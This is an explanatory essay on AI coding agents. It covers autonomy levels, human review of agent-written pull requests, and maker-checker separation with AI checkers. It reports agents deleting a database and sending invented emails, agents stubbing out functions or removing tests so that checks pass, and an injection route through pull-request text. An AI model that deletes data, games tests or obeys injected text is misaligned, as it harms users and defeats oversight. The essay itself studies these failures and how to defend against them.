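| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 2.1 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 84 m |
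| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 3.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 131 m |

The last column assumes perfect braking, which gets stronger as the car slows because taking the bend then requires less grip. A driver who only steers faces the same bend in both rows, but setting the cruise control 5 m/s faster increases her stopping distance by more than half. At about 34 m/s, taking the bend would use all the grip and leave none for braking.

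Braking also affects steering. *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) gives a formula for the cornering force a tyre has left while it brakes. If the cruise control brakes at 3 m/s² for a lorry at 30 m/s, the tyres have only 2.5 m/s² left for turning. The bend requires 3.0 m/s², so the car runs wide however well the driver steers.

On a dry road, with μ at 0.8, the same increase in speed cuts the available braking by only a little, from 7.6 to 7.2 m/s². The driver and the cruise control can then work almost independently, which helps explain why Level 1 is practical on most trips. Real tyres are more complicated than this formula. *Mission Performance* (2026), a paper on autonomous racing, uses an adjustable ellipse with different limits for braking and cornering, but the trade-off is the same.

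A system that controls both steering and speed can plan for the trade-off between them. The speed planner in *Coordinated PSO-PID based longitudinal control with LPV-MPC based lateral control* (2025) calculates the highest safe speed from the road's curvature and the available grip before the car starts to turn. With adaptive cruise control alone, the driver has to judge the safe speed herself, even though she has handed speed control to the car.

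### How the specification joins code and tests

Whoever writes the code and whoever writes the expected answers for its tests both rely on their reading of the specification.

The online shop wants discount codes to expire at midnight in the customer's time zone. The team means the time zone the customer is currently in, but the agent uses the one for the customer's home address. For a customer from Madrid who is visiting New York, the agent's code makes the discount expire at six in the evening New York time. The agent then writes a test that checks for this behavior, and the test passes.

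Sion and April (2026) describe the general problem in *Who Verifies the Builder?* If an agent derives both its program and its tests from a misreading of the specification, the program can pass the tests even though both are wrong, so a pass shows only that the agent was consistent.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a related effect. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for short programming tasks, then had models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. In both conditions the tests ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average, so a team that checked only line coverage, a common measure of testing, would not have noticed the difference.

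Separate testing still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect. Most of the models were also small, and stronger models may do better.

The effect also appears with real bugs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) asked 11 models to write tests for methods from open-source Java projects. When the code in the prompt contained a bug, the models wrote more tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one. Adding a description of the intended behaviour did not help much unless the researchers also removed the buggy code.

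Sion and April, however, found no shared misreading in their own experiment. They had an agent build three small services from precise specifications, five times each, and all 15 programs were correct. But the agent's tests did leave gaps. One service used a key to prevent duplicate payments. The agent correctly tied this key to the user rather than the login session but never tested this, so a later change could have broken it without failing any of the agent's tests.

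Precise specifications may be the software counterpart of a dry road. When there is little to misread, one agent can write both the code and the tests with less risk. It is hard to tell when a specification is that precise, though. An engineer can estimate tire grip and calculate how much braking is left, but nobody has a similar formula for how ambiguous a specification is.

The two kinds of coupling also call for opposite arrangements. Steering and speed compete for grip, which is a reason to give both to one controller that can slow the car before it turns. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 can therefore improve coordination. In software, code and tests depend on the same reading of the specification, and a test reveals more when its writer has read the specification independently. That is a reason to have different parties write them. The equivalent step in software, from an agent that writes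 only the code to one that also writes the tests, removes the check that an independent reading provides.

### Where the two kinds of work differ

Software steps mostly happen one after another, so a person can inspect the code before anyone deploys it, without having to take over mid-task as a driver might in a bend. This makes partial automation easier for agents than for cars. But mistakes in one step also carry over into the next. A driver sees the car drift towards the lane line straight away, whereas a misread time zone can get through writing, testing and review without anyone noticing.

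The slower pace of software review helps even more. Even at SAE International's Level 3, a person may have only several seconds to take over, but a pull request can wait until morning, and the reviewer can ask a colleague about it. This advantage disappears when an agent acts directly on a live system, as Lemkin's agent did when it deleted his database.

At Levels 1 and 2, a driver has to supervise continuously because the car keeps going even if she stops watching. A pull request waits for the reviewer's approval, so inattention causes delay instead of harm. This is probably the best reason to expect partial automation to work better for agents than for cars. But it works only if the reviewer looks at the change before approving it, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents that need a person's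 approval. Review before the merge also doesn't stop commands the agent runs earlier.

The last difference is that a team can often undo a software change, while a crash is permanent. This makes it safer to let agents try things, but restoring the old code does not unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. Later changes may also already depend on the faulty one.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied that last case in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request built on whatever code the previous one had left, and nobody told the agents about their mistakes. The agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains.

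The drop to 51% is not surprising in itself, since 20 requests that each independently had a 95% chance of success would all succeed only 36% of the time. Requests built on broken code failed about twice as often as those built on working code, which is more informative. This was partly because requests after a mistake tended to be harder, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the human developers' code. The agents repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. When an agent fixed a mistake after being told that verification had failed, the mistake no longer affected the next request.

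Undoing a change takes little work if someone notices the problem early. A team that checks each change before asking for the next gets most of this benefit, but one that lets an agent work through twenty requests overnight may have to undo most of the changes.

### How autonomy scales treat partial automation

Researchers have proposed many scales of agent autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts them by whether they measure the tasks the agent can perform, the agent's role, or the user's role.

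Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

Their example is a report on the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is a collaborator, the agent reads and summarizes other reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. This is a split by subfunction, but the user chooses it for that one report. The collaborator level does not fix who does which task, so the two could swap on the next report.

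Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, draw on both Feng and colleagues' levels and the driving levels. They define six levels for coding agents by what the agent may do and what the person still approves:

| Level | What the agent does | What the person approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggests the next words or lines of code | Every suggestion |
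| 1 | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
| 2 | Proposes edits across several files | Each set of changes |
| 3 | Runs commands and tests, and installs software | Individual commands or risky steps, while supervising the session |
| 4 | Plans, writes, tests and submits a change | The finished result, such as a pull request |
| 5 | Starts maintenance and improvement work by itself | The agent's policies, and exceptions to them |

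Level 3 on this scale looks most like Level 2 driving in J3016, because the person has to supervise while the agent acts. At Level 4 on this scale, the person stops supervising and reviews the result at a checkpoint. J3016 has no level for this arrangement.

None of these scales allocates named subfunctions quite as J3016 does. *Soei* (2026) comes close, with successive levels that let an agent propose code, edit files, hand back finished edits, and eventually merge and deploy. An agent must meet evidence requirements to reach each level and can later lose it. J3016's Level 1 allows either steering or speed control, but each level in *Soei* adds to the ones below, so there is no level for an agent that writes only the tests or one that only deploys code people have written.

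*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's level of autonomy vary with the task, the context and how the team works together, rather than using one level for the whole job. The same agent could carry out assigned testing work but only make suggestions about design. A team could use this scheme to record a split by subfunction, though it does not recommend any particular split.

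In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model, nine contributors used a five-level scale to rate how much of their research and development work agents could do in 11 categories. Experimentation and deployment reached Level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm stayed around Level 2, a difference that an average would have hidden. The ratings are the contributors' judgements of their own project, and they describe what agents were doing, not how the work should be divided.

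### Whether agents should borrow the driving levels

The best argument for borrowing from J3016 is that it has worked as a common language. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites it as evidence that a scale of automation can support both regulation and industry practice. Jha and colleagues also follow J3016 in applying levels to how a system is used, not to the product, so the same coding agent can be at Level 2 when a person approves every change and at Level 4 when it works unattended.

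J3016's line between Levels 2 and 3, which separates systems that need watching from those that ask for help, is also useful for software work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies a scale by Mirsky that draws a similar line. It places the agents it studied at Level 2 because they could send email and run commands but could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. Users therefore can't count on such an agent to ask for help.

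The numbers themselves are less helpful, because "Level 2" means several things. In J3016, it means a car that steers and controls its speed under supervision. For Feng and colleagues, it means an agent that collaborates with its user. In *Data Agents* (2026), which uses a scale inspired by J3016, it means an agent that can perceive its environment and interact with databases and other tools. That definition describes an ability but doesn't specify what the person does. A manager who hears that a coding agent is "Level 2" could reasonably take it to mean any of these.

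A single number also doesn't show how the work is divided. J3016 can summarize driving in one level because it uses the same six subtasks for every car and assigns whatever the system does not do to the driver. Software teams divide their work in different ways, and the steps that aren't automated may belong to several people or to nobody. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises a similar objection to companies that report only the overall share of their AI research at each level of automation. If agents lead a quarter of the tasks, they might lead a quarter of the tasks in every project, or all the tasks in one project out of four. The overall figure would be the same, but in the second case people would lead none of the tasks in a whole line of research.

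Numbered levels can also make more autonomy look like progress. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) addresses this with separate scales for what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. A high capability score would not by itself give an agent permission to deploy code.

The useful part of J3016 for agents is its method of listing the subtasks and saying who performs each one, who has to notice problems and who takes over. For the shop, the agent might write the code and the developer the tests, while a colleague reviews and merges the change and the engineer on call watches for errors and rolls it back if necessary. The list takes longer to read than "Level 2", but the engineer can see from it that she is responsible for the rollback.

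## What happens when agents write the code and people review and merge it?

At the online shop, the colleague who reviews and merges the agent's changes is the last person to look at them before customers use them. Many software teams divided the work this way in 2026, and their reviewers had trouble keeping up.

### From the request to the pull request

A developer describes a change to an agent. The agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, tries again if they fail, and opens a pull request. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish "sync" agents, which write code alongside the developer, from "async" agents, which work alone until they finish. An async agent produces the entire pull request, leaving people to write the request and to review, merge and release the code.

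Agents also do some of the reviewing. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent, according to the company's guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*. GitHub's automated reviewer, Copilot code review, has processed over 60 million reviews. These figures count reviews, so they don't show how much of the code agents write.

Reviewing a pull request also doesn't cover what the agent did while preparing it. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes asking an agent at Google to create a button. The agent, which was running with automatic approval, clicked the new button, reached an old email system with no safeguards, and sent fifty colleagues messages full of invented content.

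### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

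AI use probably doesn't account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Human review became less common and less thorough:

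| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers did about as much detailed reviewing as they had before, but on a much smaller share of the changes. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, though this seems less likely when each reviewer has twice as many to get through.

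Reviewers do not seem to have singled out AI-written code for less attention. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company attributed to AI were as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations. The review rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting by contributor removed the gap. People running fleets of agents had the lowest rate, at under 30%, down from about 50% in early 2024. The number of changes each person produces may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote them.

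Other collections of agent-written pull requests show even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests, of which about 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had visible human involvement. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests it studied. These numbers may understate how much review happens, because a developer who runs a project alone can read a change and merge it without commenting.

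### Whether agents' code is worse

The evidence on quality is mixed. GitHub cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' changes contained more duplicated code and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) than people's. Reviewers nevertheless felt better about approving the agents' code. But He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026) in which code that developers had written with AI was no harder for others to maintain. Developers helped write that code, so the result may not apply to changes an agent makes alone.

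*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no such difference at their company, but AI-authored changes there took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

GitHub also warns of security flaws that tests can miss, such as a missing permission check. The shop's agent might write code that lets any customer redeem a discount meant for someone else, and every test would still pass if the tests only covered the rightful customer. Another flaw is an automated workflow that passes the text of a pull request to an AI model and then runs the model's output as a command. A stranger could put instructions in that text and get them carried out with the project's permissions. GitHub doesn't estimate how common either flaw is.

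### A hypothetical count of missed defects

Suppose 10% of a team's changes are defective and its reviewers catch 80% of those. Suppose the team then increases its output by the same factor as the company that He and colleagues studied. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Changes | Defective | Catch rate | Defects let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
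| More changes, equally good review | 2,090 | 209 | 80% | 42 |
| More changes, weaker review | 2,090 | 209 | 60% | 84 |

Even if reviewers still catch 80% of defects, the number they miss doubles. If they catch only 60%, the number quadruples, because the share they miss also doubles, from 20% to 40%. Such a fall is plausible when reviewers have less time for each change. Boonstra describes colleagues who approved a constant stream of small requests by reflex, and reviewers who rarely write code themselves may also lose some of the skill they need.

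Agents that introduce fewer defects could offset this. To let through only 20 defects among 2,090 changes, the team would need a defect rate of 4.8% at the original catch rate, or 2.4% at the lower one. In Boonstra's experience at Google, the ratio of bugs to code stayed the same as development sped up, though she gives no measurements.

### What a flat revert rate shows

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality here, because the company had made it easier to merge a change without human review.

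The revert rate is more informative, but it can stay the same while more defects reach customers. Suppose the hypothetical team's reviewers reject only defective changes, and the team notices and reverts half of the defects that get through. It reverts 10 changes at first, about 1.1% of those it merges. With more changes and equally good review, it reverts 21, which is still 1.1%, but the number of defects reaching customers has doubled.

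With the weaker review, the team would revert 42 changes, or 2.1%. A flat revert rate is therefore some evidence that review did not get that much worse, provided the team still notices half of the defects that get through. If it noticed only a quarter, it would revert 21 changes and the rate would again be 1.1%. The team may well notice fewer defects if its members have read less of the code.

Teams can also fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-authored change, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost the same amount, so they may just have been busier. He and colleagues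 conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on defects or incidents and do not rule out problems that develop more slowly.

### More code than finished software

If people limit how fast changes move forward, much faster coding should increase the amount of finished software only modestly. Demirer and colleagues tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

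Using all three generations of tools (autocomplete, sync agents and async agents) raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The commit and release figures are not quite comparable. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for async agents, because these cannot release software themselves. But the same pattern appears for sync agents alone, which raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

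Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. A simplified version for one stage, with equal weights, is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here X is the code coming in, H is the human effort available to review and release it, and Y is the output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If X, H and Y all start at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, unless people also put in more effort or the agents took over some of their work.

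Review may not be the only bottleneck. A team that releases monthly can double the changes in each release without releasing more often. Still, Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in usage, so the extra code does not seem to have led to much more software that people wanted.

### When the engineering works but the result does not

A reviewer also has to judge whether the work was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work where this is hard to judge. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed in ways that affect a model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8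 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the original authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas and dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

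Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses that the human authors did. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to try a different approach. A person who checked in on the first day might have sent the agent back to its other ideas. By the time the authors saw the finished papers, they could do little but reject them.

This was a small study. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. The results concern open-ended research, and agents may do much better when someone can specify in advance what a correct result looks like.

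### Porting Bun to Rust

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is the strongest case for merging code that nobody has reviewed line by line. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner first wrote it in the programming language Zig, but memory errors kept making it crash, and Rust, another language, can automatically prevent many of those errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how up to 64 instances of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. The merged change added more than a million lines. The models cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

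No person could have read a million lines in that time. Sumner relied most on Bun's existing test suite, which had more than a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as it had tested the Zig one. He merged only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and turned the results into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. This resembles the rule that nobody approves their own work, although reviewers that share a model with the writer may miss the same mistakes. The Rust compiler, which translates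 the code into a runnable program, then found about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix.

Sumner mostly supervised this process. He read the agents' output, checked that the automated reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point the agents were getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

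The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before and then stopped working. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust left a line out of the release version because it was inside a debug-only check, which broke part of Bun's development server. The team has fixed all 19, and Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has shipped the Rust port in its coding tool Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy.

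Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is not a neutral source. The released program and its wide use are still good evidence that the approach worked. But the task suited the approach unusually well, because the old program already defined the correct behaviour in almost every case and Sumner knew that program thoroughly. When the shop asks for a new rule on expiring discounts, there is no earlier version to compare with, so someone has to decide what the correct behaviour is.

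### What teams can change

Smaller changes are easier to understand. GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request when it touches more than five unrelated files or when they can't state its purpose in one sentence. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Splitting a change helps only if the parts can stand alone, so it is better to divide the work before the agent starts. When Boonstra's team tried to divide one enormous pull request, the first part needed the second, the second needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. The main version was broken by the end of the week.

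Agreeing on a specification first also moves some human judgement to a point where it can still change the result. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes such a process at Salesforce. Before writing any code, the agents list their assumptions and open questions. They answer what they can from the existing code and ask a person only about real decisions. For one feature, the only question they asked was whether removing a link to a data field should clear the whole value or keep its fixed text. At the shop, agents following this process might have asked which time zone applies to a travelling customer. Pandey reports on only two pieces of work at his own company, so his account shows that the process can work but not how often it does.

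People can enforce such a decision by writing tests. The developer could write a test in which a customer from Madrid uses a discount code in New York at seven in the evening. The agent's mistaken version, which ends the discount at six, would fail. Rerunning the test on every later change takes almost no effort, whereas a reviewer has to read each new change from scratch. Writing tests is therefore probably the best use of scarce review time, although tests cover only the cases someone thought of. The agent must also not be able to weaken the tests without anyone noticing. GitHub warns that some agents get a failing change through by removing tests or skipping checks, and advises reviewers to block any such change unless it is explicitly justified.

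Boonstra's team lets reviewers approve a change on the condition that it passes its tests, which saves up to 12 hours when colleagues are in different time zones. This is reasonable if the tests are independent of the code, but the team also requires AI-generated tests, which may share the code's mistakes.

A limit on open pull requests protects reviewers' time. Suppose the shop's reviewers can check 40 changes properly in a week. With 80 waiting, a new change waits about two weeks, and reviewers are tempted to approve some unread. With a limit of 20, the wait is about half a week, and a developer who wants to start another agent may first have to help review a colleague's change. The drawback is that agents are sometimes idle, which is hard to defend to a manager who counts merged pull requests. He and colleagues recommend less strict measures: setting targets for how much people review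 and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

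## Why keep the one who does the work apart from the one who checks it?

A limit on open pull requests gives reviewers time to read each change, but that helps only if they can see mistakes the writer missed. Banks have worked on this problem for much longer than software teams. Under a rule called maker-checker, or dual control, whoever prepares a transaction may not approve it. When a clerk enters a £40,000 payment to a supplier, the money doesn't move until a colleague releases it. A dishonest clerk therefore needs an accomplice, and the colleague may catch an extra zero typed by mistake.

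### From bank payments to pull requests

David Clark and David Wilson built this separation into a model of data integrity in 1987. In their model, people can change important records only through approved procedures, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Nash and Poland, two security consultants, later examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. The product enforced a sensible separation of duties without meeting Clark and Wilson's rules. Nash and Poland also discuss "dynamic" separation, in which a clerk might enter one payment and release another, as long as she never does both for the same payment. Code review works this way, since most developers on a team both write code and review other people's.

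NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's catalogue of security controls, lists separation of duties as control AC-5. The control's rationale, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reprints, is mostly about dishonesty. Separation addresses the abuse of authorized privileges and reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". This does not establish whether the second person will also notice an honest mistake.

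Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of rules against tampering with software before it reaches users. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), extended the rules to writing and reviewing source code. At the highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version. This is meant to make malicious changes harder and the code more likely to reflect what the organization intended. The requirement was controversial among contributors. In an April 2025 post, SLSA (2025) called two-party review the strongest control against many kinds of source tampering, but acknowledged that small projects can find it very difficult to adopt.

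Teams usually enforce such rules through branch protection, settings that block a merge until the change has the required approvals. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests. A team can also set approvals to lapse when the code changes, which matters with agents because they can keep editing after approval. But repository owners and administrators can merge without any approval.

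Maker-checker works only if the maker and the checker are separate parties, the checker has nothing to gain from letting a bad change through, and the two tend to make different mistakes. Two bank clerks usually meet these conditions well enough, but a developer and her agent may not.

### Is a developer with an agent one party or two?

Suppose the shop's developer asks Copilot's coding agent to change the expiry time of the discount codes, and then approves the pull request. The log shows two accounts, but GitHub counts them as one party. Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, her approval does not count towards the required number of approvals, and another reviewer must approve the change. This is clearly right as a defence against fraud, because a dishonest developer could otherwise ask the agent for a fraudulent change and then approve it herself.

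Many agents run on the developer's computer and act under her credentials. The pull request carries her name, so GitHub treats her as the author and correctly requires a colleague to approve it. But the record doesn't show which changes she wrote and which she only requested from the agent.

Shared credentials become a bigger problem when the agent can also approve changes. If one developer's agent writes a change under her name and another developer's agent approves it under his, the log shows two people agreeing, though neither may have read the change. SLSA already requires that nobody be able to control or influence multiple accounts with review privileges, since that person could effectively approve their own changes. Giving each agent its own account, without the right to approve, would keep the log accurate.

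SLSA's rules work fairly well for an agent with its own account. The agent is not a trusted person, so two people must review its change. The developer who requested the change can be one of them, but she has to review it, a step she could have skipped by uploading it under her own name.

An organization may also make an exception for a "trusted robot", such as a program that routinely updates third-party libraries. It can let the robot merge changes without two reviewers, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A hosted coding agent might technically meet this condition, since the developer using it can't alter its program. But she can change what it does by typing a different request, which was not true of the older robots.

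By contrast, on 1 September 2026 GitHub began letting administrators count an approval from its automated reviewer towards the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If the shop required one approval and turned this on everywhere, a developer could write and merge a change without another person seeing it. This may be fine for a spelling correction on a help page, but it would not satisfy SLSA's two-person requirement.

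### A checker with a reason to refuse

A clerk who releases payments has a reason to be careful, because she gains nothing from a fraudulent payment and may lose her job over it. An AI agent has no job to lose, so the closest substitute is to give the agent that checks the work a different objective from the agent that does it.

OpenAI's Auto-review, a feature of Codex, uses a separate agent whose only job is to decide whether a proposed action should go ahead. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. Anthropic's classifier, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations,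 because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision.

Without this separation, models rate their own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rated code changes and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or just after producing them. In a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a faulty one. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Ratings rose most for faulty patches, which are the ones a checker needs to catch.

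The effect depended on where the code appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and giving models more room to reason did not reliably help. Khullar and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer ones have since replaced, and the effect did not appear for every model in every setting. Still, there is little reason to take the risk when a team can easily open a new conversation for the review.

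### When the checker makes the same mistake

Having a second model check the work in a fresh conversation does not help if it misreads the specification just as the first one did. Suppose 10% of changes are defective, and the checker, whose errors are unrelated to the writer's, misses 20% of the defective ones. Then 2% of all changes are defective and get through.

Now suppose that half of the defects come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, and that it always misses these. Those account for 5% of all changes. The checker still misses 20% of the other defects, which adds 1%, so 6% get through. In general, if d is the share of changes with defects, s the share of those defects that come from the shared misunderstanding, and m the miss rate for the rest, the share that gets through is

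d × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Who checks | Defective changes let through if no misunderstanding is shared | If half the defects come from a shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 2% | 6% |
| Two checkers of the same kind | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Ten checkers of the same kind | Almost none | 5% |
| One such checker and one person who does not share the misunderstanding | 0.4% | 1.2% |

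The last row assumes that the person also misses 20% of defects of either kind. She is no more careful than the automated checker, but she removes most of the defects it misses. In practice, a checker that shares a misunderstanding may sometimes catch the resulting defect anyway, so the true figures would be less extreme.

Two copies of one model are therefore not independent in the way the rule needs, even in separate conversations. Using a different model may not be enough either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges err on the same items when they choose the better of two answers. The number of independent judges that n judges are worth is roughly

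n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Ten judges built on smaller, openly available models had a ρ of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. A majority vote among them was right 93% of the time, against 92% for the average single judge.

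Those judges were choosing between answers, not reviewing code. Some of the overlap may also come from items whose official answer is wrong or debatable, since good judges would all be marked wrong on those. But other work also suggests that models share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of automated grader and found that they repeated nearly all of that grader's confident errors.

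Studies disagree about whether it helps to use a checker from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped substantially more between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average correlation of 0.42 between the most capable models from different companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. Using a different company's model has little downside, but a team should not count the result as a second independent opinion.

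An independent checker is useful only if it is also accurate enough. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, mixing strong and weak models gave more independence, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the strongest models and those of the smaller ones. But the mixed panel of eleven was right slightly less often than the three models from different companies alone, because the weaker judges made more mistakes. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel did best.

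### Four ways to arrange making and checking

At the shop, the work of making a change and checking it can fall to people and agents in four ways:

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes the change and a person checks it | The person may know what the specification was meant to say | Reviewers run short of time and may lose familiarity with the code |
| A person makes the change and an agent checks it | The person understands the code, and the agent checks every line without getting bored | The agent may not know whether the change is worth making |
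| An agent makes the change and another agent checks it | Checking can keep pace with writing | Both may misread the specification in the same way |
| A person approves each action as the agent works | The person can stop a harmful action before it happens | Attention fades over dozens of requests |

When an agent makes the change, it matters which person checks it. The developer who requested the discount-code change knows which time zone she meant, so she is the person most likely to notice that the agent used the wrong one, even though GitHub doesn't count her approval. But if she is wrong about what customers want, the agent has probably repeated her mistake, and only a colleague is likely to question it. A team trying to catch misunderstandings therefore needs both reviews, though a rule designed to stop fraud would disregard hers.

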